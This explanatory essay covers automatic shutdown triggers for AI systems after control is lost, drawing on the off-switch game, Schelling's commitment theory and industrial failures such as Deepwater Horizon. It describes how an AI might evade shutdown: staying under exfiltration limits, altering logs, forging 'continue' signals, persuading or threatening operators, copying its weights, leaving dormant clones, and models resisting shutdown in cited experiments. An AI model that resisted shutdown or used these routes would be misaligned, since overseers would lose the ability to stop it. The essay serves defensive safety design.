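# Automatic shutdown of AI systems after control has been lost

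## What is a shutdown trigger, and when is control already lost?

A shutdown trigger is an arrangement, fixed in advance, that stops an AI system once its operators no longer control it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for policymakers who want such a mechanism, compares it to the equipment in refineries and chemical plants that halts a process when instruments detect hazardous conditions. The comparison is limited because an AI system, unlike a refinery, might act to keep itself running, and its operators might not know that there is anything to stop. For now, shutdown triggers for AI are mostly an idea. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, calls the AI kill switch "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality" (quoted in Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*).

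### What there is to stop

"Switching off an AI" can mean switching off a model, a system or an agent. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of AI scientists, defines an AI model as a program, usually learned from data, that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is one or more models together with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter. An AI agent makes plans and carries out many steps, such as creating files, acting on websites and handing tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. Shutdown triggers matter mostly for agents, since a model that only answers questions does nothing between one question and the next.

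A trained model consists of its weights, a file of numbers that anyone with access can copy. Running the model, called inference, means loading the weights onto chips and computing outputs from them. For large models this usually happens in a data centre, a building full of chips with its own power supply, cooling and network lines. To act on other computers, an agent also needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open accounts.

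An operator who ends inference still has the weights on disk and can load them again. Revoking the agent's credentials locks it out of its accounts but leaves it running. Neither step affects a copy running on hardware that the trigger does not control.

### Losing control

Song and colleagues use "control" roughly as engineers do, to mean that people monitor a system after building it and intervene where needed. Control can fail because people no longer see what the system is doing, or because they see it but cannot change it.

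The definition of "loss of control" that best suits shutdown triggers comes from the RAND research institute. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The failure of oversight is the better basis for a trigger, because a trigger based on the consequences fires too late. On that basis, people have lost control once their oversight stops adequately constraining the system, whether or not anyone has noticed.

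Other definitions are stricter. The 2026 International AI Safety Report limits "loss of control" to systems outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts this definition. It makes sense for planning against catastrophe, but it implies that if a trigger can easily stop a system, nobody had lost control of it. RAND's wording allows for a loss that somebody reverses in a second by opening a circuit breaker.

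Some definitions of loss of control are much looser. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quote a US Senate bill that includes any system behaving contrary to its instructions or operating beyond its intended scope. Read literally, this includes a chatbot that ignores a formatting request, so a shutdown trigger based on that wording would fire constantly. Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition in the literature and worry that this encourages false alarms.

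Misuse differs from loss of control because a person still controls the model. When a criminal uses an AI model to break into a bank, the model is doing what its user asks. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest narrower remedies for misuse, such as blocking the offender's internet address or access to the model.

Ordinary breakdown also differs from loss of control, though the boundary is less clear. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report lists invented facts, faulty code and misleading medical advice as reliability failures and treats loss of control separately. As long as people can catch the bad code and correct it, the system is broken but under control. However, Stix and colleagues argue that a "pure malfunction", with no unintended goal behind it, could cause a loss of control,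 and that such malfunctions might still occur even if researchers learned to give AI systems exactly the goals they intend.

People can also lose control of an AI system that does not resist them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss, in which the system circumvents or opposes oversight, from passive loss, in which competition and trust lead people to hand over decisions until these grow too complex or opaque for anyone to check. A sensor that looks only for evasion would miss passive loss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) allows for both instantaneous losses and losses that take years.

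### The time when nobody knows

Stopping a system is easy before control is lost. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." Once people discover that control has been lost, they may have trouble finding the system, and stopping it may be hard and expensive, but they at least know they have to try.

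The difficult period is after control has been lost but before anyone has noticed. The power cable is still there and the kill switch may work, but nobody has a reason to use either. The logs look normal, perhaps because the system has altered them or because nobody installed an instrument to measure what is going wrong. Asking the staff doesn't help if their opinion comes from the same logs. Feldgoise and colleagues describe an agent that has escaped its contained environment "unbeknownst to the model deployer", and expect that stopping it may take a combination of broader measures and more coordination.

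Delay also makes every later step harder. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Gruetzemacher notes that in the fastest cases, events could move too quickly for humans to decide how to respond.

Warning scales alone don't close the gap between losing control and noticing the loss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades the danger up to Level 5, at which control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures no longer work. The lower levels depend on what people have observed in research and in incidents with deployed systems, so a well-hidden loss might not raise the level at all. A shutdown trigger meant for this period must be able to fire before anyone concludes that control is gone.

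### The parts of a trigger

Every trigger has a sensor, a rule and an actuator, which stops the system. It also needs a way to confirm that the system has stopped. Suppose a company worries that an agent might send its own weights out of the data centre. The company puts a counter on the outgoing network line, sets an hourly volume that it will treat as a sign of trouble, and connects the counter to a breaker that cuts the building's electricity. A status page then shows whether the power is off.

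The counter is the sensor, and if its software runs on a machine the agent administers, the agent can change the reading. Other evidence has the same weakness, often to a greater degree. Logs come from the computers the agent works on, and self-reports come from the agent itself. Safety tests also depend on the agent's behaviour, and Somani and colleagues caution that models may behave differently in a test than in use.

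The rule limits hourly volume. An agent that knows or guesses the limit can send the file slowly enough to stay below it, and an agent with write access to the company's code might raise it. Choosing the limit is also difficult. Somani and colleagues reported in 2025 that no clear thresholds existed for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response.

The shutdown command has to reach the breaker, and perhaps needs a password. If the command goes over the network that the agent uses, the agent may be able to block it. The breaker may also belong to another company. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that whoever has technical control over a cutoff, at any level from the chip to the network, need not be the AI's developer. An employee of that other company then has to believe the request and act on it. Stix and colleagues expect that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed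 people into granting them extra permissions, and an agent could use the same skill to talk the employee out of cutting the power.

Confirming a shutdown is a separate step because an actuator can fire without stopping anything. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A breaker could therefore open and a status page report that the power is off while the agent keeps running on generators. The agent may also be able to reach the equipment that runs the status page. Reading a meter on the chips' power supply in person gives better evidence, but only about that building. Gruetzemacher raises the possibility that a hostile system leaves dormant clones on scattered devices, or restarts itself once people relax the containment.

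All of these parts can fail at once. If one administrator's password gives access to the counter, the rule, the breaker and the status page, anyone who has it can disable the whole trigger. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single fault or attacker disables several safeguards that people had thought were independent.

### Kill switch, dead man's switch, watchdog

A kill switch, such as the emergency stop button on an escalator, works when someone activates it. That person has to notice the trouble, be able to reach the switch and be willing to use it, so a kill switch is of little use while a loss of control goes unnoticed.

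A dead man's switch acts when an expected signal from people fails to arrive. On a lawn mower, the user holds a lever against the handle, and US law requires the blade to stop within three seconds of the user letting go. Nobody has to recognise an emergency, so the mower stops even if the user faints.

A watchdog timer also waits for a signal, but the signal comes from the machine's own program. Stajano and Anderson (2000), in *The Grenade Timer*, imagine a prepaid electricity meter whose badly written program gets stuck in a loop, so the meter can no longer cut the power when the credit runs out. The usual precaution is a watchdog, a counter that runs down towards zero and restarts the processor when it gets there. A working program prevents the restart by reloading the counter, which a stuck program cannot do.

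A program's failure to reload a shutdown counter is the wrong trigger for an AI that has escaped oversight. Reloading the counter shows only that the program is running, and an AI beyond anyone's control may still run normally. Stajano and Anderson identified a related weakness in simple processors that give all code the same privileges. If the operating system can set the counter on such a processor, so can the program that the counter is supposed to limit, and that program can keep itself running indefinitely. Their remedy was a counter that no software, including the operating system, can reload once it has started, so it always expires on schedule.

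Even without an adversary, a shutdown timer can fail if it depends on the software it is meant to stop. Ganssle's *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* gives the example of the Clementine spacecraft, which launched in January 1994, mapped the moon and then left for an asteroid. In May its processor locked up, probably after a software crash, and fired thrusters until the fuel was nearly gone. The designers had written a timeout to stop runaway thrusters, but it ran in software and hung along with everything else. The processor had a built-in hardware watchdog, but the team had left it unused over the lead software designer's objections.

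### What silence should mean

A broken wire can't be distinguished from a working wire that carries no signal, so the designer of a shutdown trigger has to choose whether the absence of a signal shuts the system down or lets it keep running.

Under a "continue unless told to stop" rule, the system keeps running when it receives no signal, so a cut wire can go unnoticed until someone sends the order to stop and nothing happens. This is a failure on demand: the trigger does not fire, or does not stop the system, when someone needs it. Under "stop unless told to continue", a cut wire stops the machine and reveals the fault at once. Train brakes work this way. Air pressure holds them off, and if the line splits or a carriage comes loose, the pressure drops and the brakes go on. Engineers call a design fail-safe when its own failure does not make things more dangerous.

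An emergency stop can have fail-safe wiring and still depend on someone pressing the button. Factories usually wire the button so that current flows until someone presses it, which means a broken wire also stops the machine. But if the operator collapses before pressing it, the machine keeps running. A dead man's switch extends the fail-safe principle to the operator, so the machine also stops if the operator can no longer act.

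A fail-safe design stops the machine whenever the "continue" signal is lost, so any loose connection causes a false trip, a shutdown when nobody has lost control. Some machines, such as aircraft engines in flight, cannot safely stop. A fail-safe design also gives no protection against a false "continue" signal. Boaters wear a cord that cuts the engine if they fall overboard, but some tie it to the boat for convenience, so the engine keeps running if they fall. An AI system might similarly forge the signal. It might not need to if its operators are at their desks, believe that all is well, and keep sending the signal themselves.

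Proposals for AI apply these ideas in different places. An expiring permission is a signed authorisation to run that lapses after a set time unless people renew it. Outside monitors watch a system from equipment it does not control and trigger a shutdown when a reading crosses a limit. Chip-level locks build the shutdown mechanism into the processor. Nitzberg, in Hall's article, suggests that each data-centre chip should operate only if it receives a particular message every minute. Other designs rely on attestation, in which a device provides cryptographic evidence of what software or workload it is running. Outside cutoffs revoke the system's accounts, disconnect it from the network or cut its power.

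## Why commit in advance instead of deciding when the time comes?

An operator could keep a kill switch and decide during an emergency whether to use it. With an automatic shutdown trigger, the operator makes that decision before anyone knows what the emergency will look like, and so gives up the chance to respond to the facts. Operators need a good reason to give up this discretion, because it is normally valuable.

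In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained why people sometimes do better by giving up an option in advance. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but insists on paying no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

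### What can go wrong on the day

An emergency may leave no time for a decision. An agent could copy a file or open new accounts in the time it takes to get two managers on the phone. If people set a shutdown rule beforehand, they can spend months debating it, and an automatic system can still apply it within a second.

Operators may also be reluctant to shut a system down. A shutdown cuts off paying customers immediately, while the harm it prevents is uncertain and nobody sees it if the shutdown works. Schelling asks how people can commit to an act they would rather not carry out when the time comes. One of his answers is to give the job to an agent whose salary or reputation depends on doing it and who does not suffer the other consequences. For AI, that could mean giving control of the shutdown to an outside body that loses nothing when the developer's revenue stops. It would have no commercial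 reason to hesitate, but it would also have little reason to avoid unnecessary shutdowns.

Even people who are willing to stop a system may disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold for shutdown. Schelling observes that one party can undo another's commitment by showing that its terms are ambiguous. A rule to shut down "if oversight seriously fails" would be easy to undo this way, since specialists have no agreed definition of loss of control. A rule to shut down when hourly outgoing data exceeds a set limit leaves less to interpret, but the amount of data may be a poor measure of what people care about.

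The person deciding whether to shut down an AI system may also be the weak point. The system could persuade the duty officer that all is well, supply false readings, or make threats. Schelling's remedy for coercion is to take the power away from the person under pressure. Some trucks in the 1950s carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and locks. A time lock on a bank vault serves much the same purpose, since a robber gains nothing by threatening a manager who cannot open it. Schelling adds that assigning watchmen in random pairs makes them harder to bribe and protects them from threats.

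These arrangements work only if the other side cannot reach anyone able to undo them. In the house example, the seller could find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. Similarly, if a chief executive can override a shutdown trigger, an AI system that fails to sway the duty officer can try the chief executive.

### Would the system let people stop it?

Much of this would be unnecessary if AI systems reliably let people switch them off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts such correction. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 that corrigible agents should tolerate or assist their programmers' attempts to alter them or turn them off, and should tend to repair safety measures that break. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's narrower version requires only that an agent shut down when someone presses a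 button, and that it not try to prevent or cause the press.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a rational machine would leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but does not know U. It has three choices:

- act at once, bypassing the switch;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
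- announce its plan and wait while the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible, weighted by probability. Without the human's help, the robot has to choose between acting and switching itself off based on its average estimate of U. That choice is worth max(E[U], 0). Waiting is always worth at least as much, and strictly more whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

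Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.7) | If the action is bad (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who is always right | +10 | 0 | 7 |
| Wait for a human who is wrong with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −20e | 7 − 13e |

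Waiting for an infallible human yields 7, compared with 1 for acting alone, because the human blocks the bad outcome. If the human errs with probability e, waiting yields 7 − 13e, which is less than 1 only if e exceeds 6/13, or about 46 percent. This robot should therefore defer even to someone who does only slightly better than a coin toss.

A more confident robot has less reason to wait. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.99, waiting stops being worthwhile once the human errs about 2 percent of the time. If it is certain that the action is good, any chance of human error makes waiting the worse choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the human's communication differently but also finds that, when the human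 is imperfectly rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain. Designers can add only so much uncertainty, however, because a robot that is too unsure of what people want is not very useful.

The result also depends on the robot having the human's interests as its goal. Suppose instead that the robot has its own goal, and the action is worth 10 to it whether or not it is good for the human. Waiting is then worth 7 on average, because the human will stop the action three times in ten, while disabling the switch is worth 10. This robot learns nothing about its own goal from the human's veto, so the veto only reduces what it can expect to gain.

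Sharing a goal with humans may not be enough to make an AI accept shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch and learn what it needs to know before deciding whether to act. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown.

It is not clear which of these cases real AI systems resemble. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that they will usually treat their goals as settled, but concedes that training which rewards deference might plausibly make corrigibility stable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a set of goals that would guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game, but only for a system that actually has those goals. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites experiments in which some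 leading models resisted shutdown when they had unfinished tasks.

Stop signals that need the system's compliance are also unreliable. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) put stop messages on web pages for misbehaving agents to read. The messages worked only some of the time and disrupted harmless agents too. The main reason to want a trigger outside the system is that cutting the power doesn't require the system's agreement, whatever its goal and however certain it is.

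### Hiding, striking first and not caring

A system that can predict what will trigger a shutdown has a reason to avoid the trigger. It might do this by behaving well or by hiding its actions, for example by sending a file slowly enough to stay under a known limit.

A harsh trigger can also make a breach worse. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, points out that a threat of all-out retaliation gives an enemy who decides to ignore it every incentive to begin with an all-out strike. Likewise, if the smallest violation brings a complete shutdown, a system that is going to commit one anyway gains nothing by keeping it small. It might do best to copy its weights elsewhere first. Graded responses reduce this incentive. If a minor violation revokes one of the system's credentials and only a major one cuts off its electricity, the system still has something to lose after a minor violation.

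In his 1956 essay, Schelling says the best defence against a threat is to carry out the act before anyone makes the threat. Operators can keep an AI system from using this defence by installing the shutdown trigger before they first run the system. Adding one later is riskier, especially if staff discuss the plan in messages the system can read.

Operators could also keep the thresholds secret, but a threat cannot deter someone who has not heard of it. Schelling calls a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. Soviet officials were aware of this. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), by the nuclear forces researcher Pavel Podvig, quotes a 1985 internal document in which Oleg Belyakov, a senior Communist Party official, complained that a proposal for fully automatic nuclear retaliation had not received enough attention. Under the proposal,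 Soviet commanders would activate the system in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary".

For AI, a reasonable compromise is to announce that a trigger exists and what it does, but keep the exact limits secret and perhaps vary them at random. The system then cannot tell how much it can get away with. Schelling's 1960 book suggests that this should deter the system better than a manager who says he might shut it down. A threat can look like a bluff if someone must later decide whether to carry it out, so an automatic mechanism gives an opponent less reason to test anyone's resolve. The compromise fails if the system can find the limits in the company's code or email, and each false trip reveals something about them.

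Deterrence also works only if the system minds being shut down. Schelling remarks that threats often cannot control madmen or small children, and an AI system might be indifferent to its own survival or might not understand that a trigger exists. This is a good argument against relying on deterrence but a weaker one against the trigger, because a shutdown can still prevent further harm after deterrence has failed, while massive nuclear retaliation at that point achieves little for the country that carries it out. A system that doesn't mind being shut down also has less reason to resist.

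### The officer who doubted the alarm

Automatic shutdown removes the person who might have recognised a false alarm. The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites on the night of 26 September 1983. According to Podvig (2025), *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, a computer reported one missile launch from the United States and, minutes later, several more. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the visual picture from the satellite did not confirm a launch, and Petrov reported the alarm as false. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting.

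Petrov relied on more than the satellite's readings. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely and that a real one would involve far more missiles. He also knew the warning system was new and that false alarms happened. An automatic rule could include some of this, such as a minimum number of missiles, but only if its designers had thought of it in advance.

The evidence does not fully support the popular story that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. Podvig judges the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The alarm had apparently gone up the chain of command automatically, and senior officers would probably have recognised it as false without him. At most, they would have issued a preliminary command, which allows the system to transmit a launch order but does not launch anything.

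Another incident that Podvig describes may be better evidence for human discretion. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the mistake and did not follow the order.

The Soviet Union also considered removing this discretion. Its Perimeter system could send launch orders by rocket directly to missile silos if an attack had destroyed the normal chain of command. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described it as almost entirely automatic. Once the general staff had activated it, electronic devices would check for a break in communications and for nearby nuclear explosions, then form the launch order, with only a small team present to carry out mechanical procedures. Podvig disagrees. Soviet documents show that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, that it lacked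 support among the leadership, and that the command system never operated that way and still required a person to assess the situation.

Blair's account is not easy to dismiss, because he interviewed people who had designed and operated the system, as well as US officials. Podvig's documents are stronger evidence on whether the automatic mode was ever in use, though he acknowledges that no outsider knows how much freedom the operators had. Perimeter carries a risk of error even with people involved. One of the three paths to accidental nuclear war that RAND modelled is a false indication of attack from the system.

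Perimeter resembles a dead man's switch, but it required evidence of nuclear explosions as well as silence from the leadership. Its designers had good reason to demand both, since a mistaken launch could kill millions of people and nobody could reverse it. Mistakenly shutting down an AI system usually does much less harm, and people can restart the system afterwards, so the designers of an automatic shutdown can accept weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on how much harm a mistaken shutdown would do.

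Unlike the sunlight that confused the Soviet software in Petrov's case, an AI system might also try to deceive the person overseeing it. It might cause a real alarm and supply a convincing explanation of why the alarm is false. People who are used to false alarms would be inclined to accept that explanation. Podvig reports that Soviet operators widely regarded their warning systems as unreliable and interpreted ambiguous signals accordingly. That habit helped in 1983, but it would have been dangerous in a real attack.

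### Stop first, review afterwards

An automatic pause followed by human review keeps some of the judgement Petrov exercised without requiring it within minutes. The trigger halts the system and leaves the weights on disk. People then investigate and restart the system if they conclude that the alarm was false. The Soviet procedure also had an early step that committed nobody to a launch and a later one that did. With AI, a machine could take the early step because a pause is usually reversible. An expiring permission goes further, since the system pauses unless people act to prevent it.

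Some services cannot pause safely, even for an hour. Before anyone installs the trigger, these services need a backup that can take over.

The review can also go wrong. A paused system cannot communicate with the reviewers, but before the pause it may have altered the logs or left a plausible explanation for them to find. The company also faces commercial pressure again, this time to restart the system, and that pressure grows the longer customers wait. Following Schelling's advice about watchmen, the company could require two randomly chosen reviewers to approve any restart and give no executive the power to overrule them.

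## How well have automatic shutdown systems worked in other industries?

Railways, oil companies and rocket builders have much more experience with automatic shutdown than AI companies do. When one of their systems fails badly, officials usually investigate and publish the cause, so the weak points are well documented.

### A pedal that stayed in place

On 31 January 2003 a passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla left Waterfall station with 47 passengers and two crew. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, the official safety investigation, an existing medical condition very probably incapacitated the driver soon afterwards. The train kept accelerating at full power, overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h and hit a rock cutting. The driver and six passengers died.

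The train in the Waterfall accident had a dead man's pedal. The driver's foot had to hold it in a set position, or the emergency brakes would come on. According to Research Data Australia, a commission of inquiry found that the pedal stayed in that position after the driver collapsed, so the brakes never came on. The pedal's position was only a rough guide to whether the driver was awake, and it gave a false "continue" signal without anyone forging one. *The Waterfall train accident* (McIntosh and Edkins, 2007) lists the pedal's poor design among the human factors behind the accident.

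The train's guard was supposed to be a second safeguard if the driver collapsed, but did not intervene either. McIntosh and Edkins also cite the working culture of drivers and guards and the communication between them, which suggests the guard was a weaker check than the railway assumed.

The railway might have discovered the problem by testing the pedal with a limp body. But it relied on accident trends to decide which risks to control, according to Rail Express' *NSW State Rail failed to manage safety*. Because the pedal failed only when a driver collapsed, the fault wouldn't show up in accident statistics until that happened.

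### A limit that stopped nothing

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, made unwanted share trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old piece of code on the router used a counter to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using this code in 2003 but left it on its servers, and in 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once activated the old code, so when Knight next traded with that setting,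 the old code started running on the eighth server. Without the counter, it kept sending orders and made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Knight had plenty of warning. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring tool did not display the limit or raise an alarm, lagged when trading was heavy, and was not connected to the router. Exceeding the limit therefore had no automatic effect, whereas a sharp price move on a stock exchange can trigger circuit breakers that pause trading.

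Knight had automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group, but it had no procedure for stopping the router, even by hand. Technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too. This is a good argument for stopping a system before diagnosing it.

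### A rocket that survived its own destruct charge

Large rockets carry explosives that can destroy them if they go off course. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, on 20 April 2023, an onboard computer automatically issued the destruct command after the rocket left its expected path, lost altitude and began to tumble, according to a company statement that Tesla Oracle reposted. All the detonators fired.

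The rocket then tumbled in one piece for about 40 seconds before the atmosphere tore it apart, as the journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan reported in Aerospace America. The sensors, the rule and the command had apparently worked, but the explosives did not break up the rocket quickly enough. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the rocket needed a much longer detonation cord. O'Callaghan found no official public account of exactly what went wrong. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2023), listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the automatic safety system.

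Automation speeds up the decision, but a slow actuator can easily cancel out the time saved. A NASA official told O'Callaghan that a human operator takes three to five seconds to decide whether to destroy a rocket, while an automatic system takes milliseconds. On this flight, the actuator's delay was about ten times as long as the time automation had saved. Nobody was hurt, because the rocket was over the sea. CBS News reports that in January 2025 the self-destruct system did blow up another Starship, three minutes after contact was lost.

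Shutdown systems that leave the decision to people have also failed. In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed near a village, killing six people by the government's count and possibly hundreds. It carried a destruct system, but a retired US Air Force officer told O'Callaghan that China chose not to use it because it feared hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. In 2017 a safety officer in New Zealand made the opposite mistake and terminated a flight unnecessarily. Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket was four minutes into its flight when a programming error in ground equipment cut off its data, which led the officer to end the flight.

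### The Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon was an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Its blowout preventer, a stack of devices for sealing the well, sat on the seabed at the top of the well. One of its last-resort safeguards was an automatic function that the industry calls a "deadman". This was supposed to close the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut through the drill pipe and then seal the well.

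The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) describes how the deadman worked. Once the crew had armed it, it would act if three conditions held together:

- the rig's electrical power and communications were gone;
- the preventer's two control pods had lost contact with each other;
- hydraulic pressure from the rig was gone.

Each pod contained two computers, and any one of the four was supposed to be able to close the blades.

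On 20 April 2010 gas from the well reached the rig and exploded, killing eleven people. The explosion probably met all three conditions, but both pods already had faults. Bad wiring in the blue pod had falsely indicated a loss of power and communications, and the pod had run down a critical battery while monitoring for the loss of hydraulic pressure. In the yellow pod, someone had miswired a valve that had to open before the blades could close. Either of the valve's two coils could open it alone, but the miswiring made them work against each other, so the valve would have stayed shut with both on. The deadman probably fired only because another battery was flat, which left just one coil with power and allowed the valve to open.

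It still didn't seal the well. The pipe had buckled to one side, and the blades punctured it without cutting through. Minutes earlier, the crew had stopped the flow by closing a different ram around the outside of the pipe, but the puncture restarted it. The Board thinks closing the earlier ram created the pressure difference that buckled the pipe, which would mean that one safeguard kept the next from working.

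The Board calls this the most likely sequence but does not completely rule out others. Some earlier investigators doubted that the deadman had worked that day. The blades might instead have closed two days later, when underwater robots triggered another emergency function. The wiring faults are more certain, because examiners found them in the recovered equipment.

Even a faultless deadman might have failed if triggered earlier in the drilling. For most of the job, the rig used pipe that was too large for the blades to cut reliably, according to the manufacturer's guidance. The rig's owner, Transocean, had a workaround that cut the pipe with a stronger ram before closing the blades, but nobody had programmed the deadman to do this.

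### Tests that miss the fault

The crew tested the blowout preventer every week, but those tests closed the blades at low pressure with no pipe in the way. In an emergency, the deadman used a separate high-pressure valve. US rules did not require anyone to test that valve or the deadman itself. A 2003 study for the US offshore regulator had warned that nobody would learn of a dead battery or sensor in such a system until the system failed in an emergency.

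US rules now require a test of the whole deadman. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objects that this test can miss a failed pod, because it succeeds if either pod works. The manufacturer's factory procedure was better because it tested each of the four computers separately. But testing parts separately can also miss faults. The miswired valve opened when either coil had power but usually stayed shut when both did. Finding every fault therefore requires testing each channel alone and all the channels together.

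A test can conceal the defect it is meant to find. At BP's Texas City refinery, technicians checked a critical alarm every six months by pushing up its float with a metal rod. This hid a defect in the float, and the alarm failed to sound before an explosion in 2005. The recommended test was to raise the liquid level, as would happen in an emergency.

### Putting a number on reliability

These cases don't show how often shutdown systems work, because officials rarely investigate a shutdown that went well. Engineers in process plants, such as refineries, instead estimate that rate for their automatic shutdown systems, which they call safety instrumented systems. Each system includes sensors, a rule and an actuator.

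The main measure of a shutdown system's reliability is its average probability of failure on demand. This determines its safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, and each step up means ten times fewer failures. At level 2, a system should fail less than once in 100 demands. A Norwegian industry guideline requires level 2 for sealing a well but sets no level for cutting the pipe first. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board says even levels 1 and 2 are hard to reach if the safeguard depends on a person responding.

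A shutdown system spends most of its life idle, so a fault can stay hidden until the next test. Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per year, and technicians test the system every T years and repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the probability that the system has failed is zero. After t years it is approximately λt, and just before the next test it is λT. The average is halfway between zero and λT:

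average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

With 0.02 hidden failures a year and a yearly test, this gives 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01, or one failure in 100 demands.

If there are two independent channels, either of which can stop the process, the probability that both have failed after t years is about (λt)². The average over the time between tests is (λT)²/3, or about 0.00013. A second channel seems to make the system 75 times as reliable.

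Real channels are rarely that independent. They may share a design, a power supply or a technician. If 5 percent of failures disable both channels at once, these common-cause failures occur at a rate of 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 a year. A second channel gives no protection against them, so the single-channel formula applies and they contribute 0.001/2 = 0.0005, about four times the contribution from independent failures.

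| Arrangement, tested yearly | From independent failures | From shared failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | n/a | 0.01 |
| Two channels, nothing shared | 0.00013 | 0 | 0.00013 |
| Two channels, 5% of failures shared | 0.00012 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| Three channels, 5% of failures shared by all | 0.000002 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The third channel hardly helps. Halving the share of common failures would help more, as would testing twice as often if the test can detect those failures. On the Deepwater Horizon, examiners found a second valve in the yellow pod miswired in much the same way as the critical one. Transocean's staff had probably rebuilt the critical valve on the rig, and nobody could find a record of them testing it. If the same person or the same bad habit caused both mistakes, any extra valves might have been miswired too.

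The formula also assumes that every test finds every fault. Suppose the yearly test misses one failure in ten, as it might if the tester just pushes on a float with a rod. The missed failures accumulate at 0.002 a year. Over ten years, they add an average of 0.002 × 10/2 = 0.01 to a single channel's probability of failure, nearly doubling it.

### What carries over to AI

Engineers count a safeguard in this kind of calculation only if it is independent of the other safeguards and of whatever starts the emergency. It must also be able to prevent the harm when it works as designed, and people must be able to check its performance. These are good requirements for AI too. For example, an operator should count two cutoffs that share an administrator account as one safeguard.

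AI companies can also test their shutdown systems more realistically than oil companies can. Oil companies rarely cut a pipe as a test because doing so can damage the blades. An AI company that has arranged backups for its customers can cut the power to a running AI system and restart it afterwards. Feldgoise and colleagues advise policymakers to ask how anyone will verify that a shutdown has worked. A full-scale drill is probably the best way to do this. The company should repeat the drill whenever the system grows, since the existing actuator may be too weak for the larger system.

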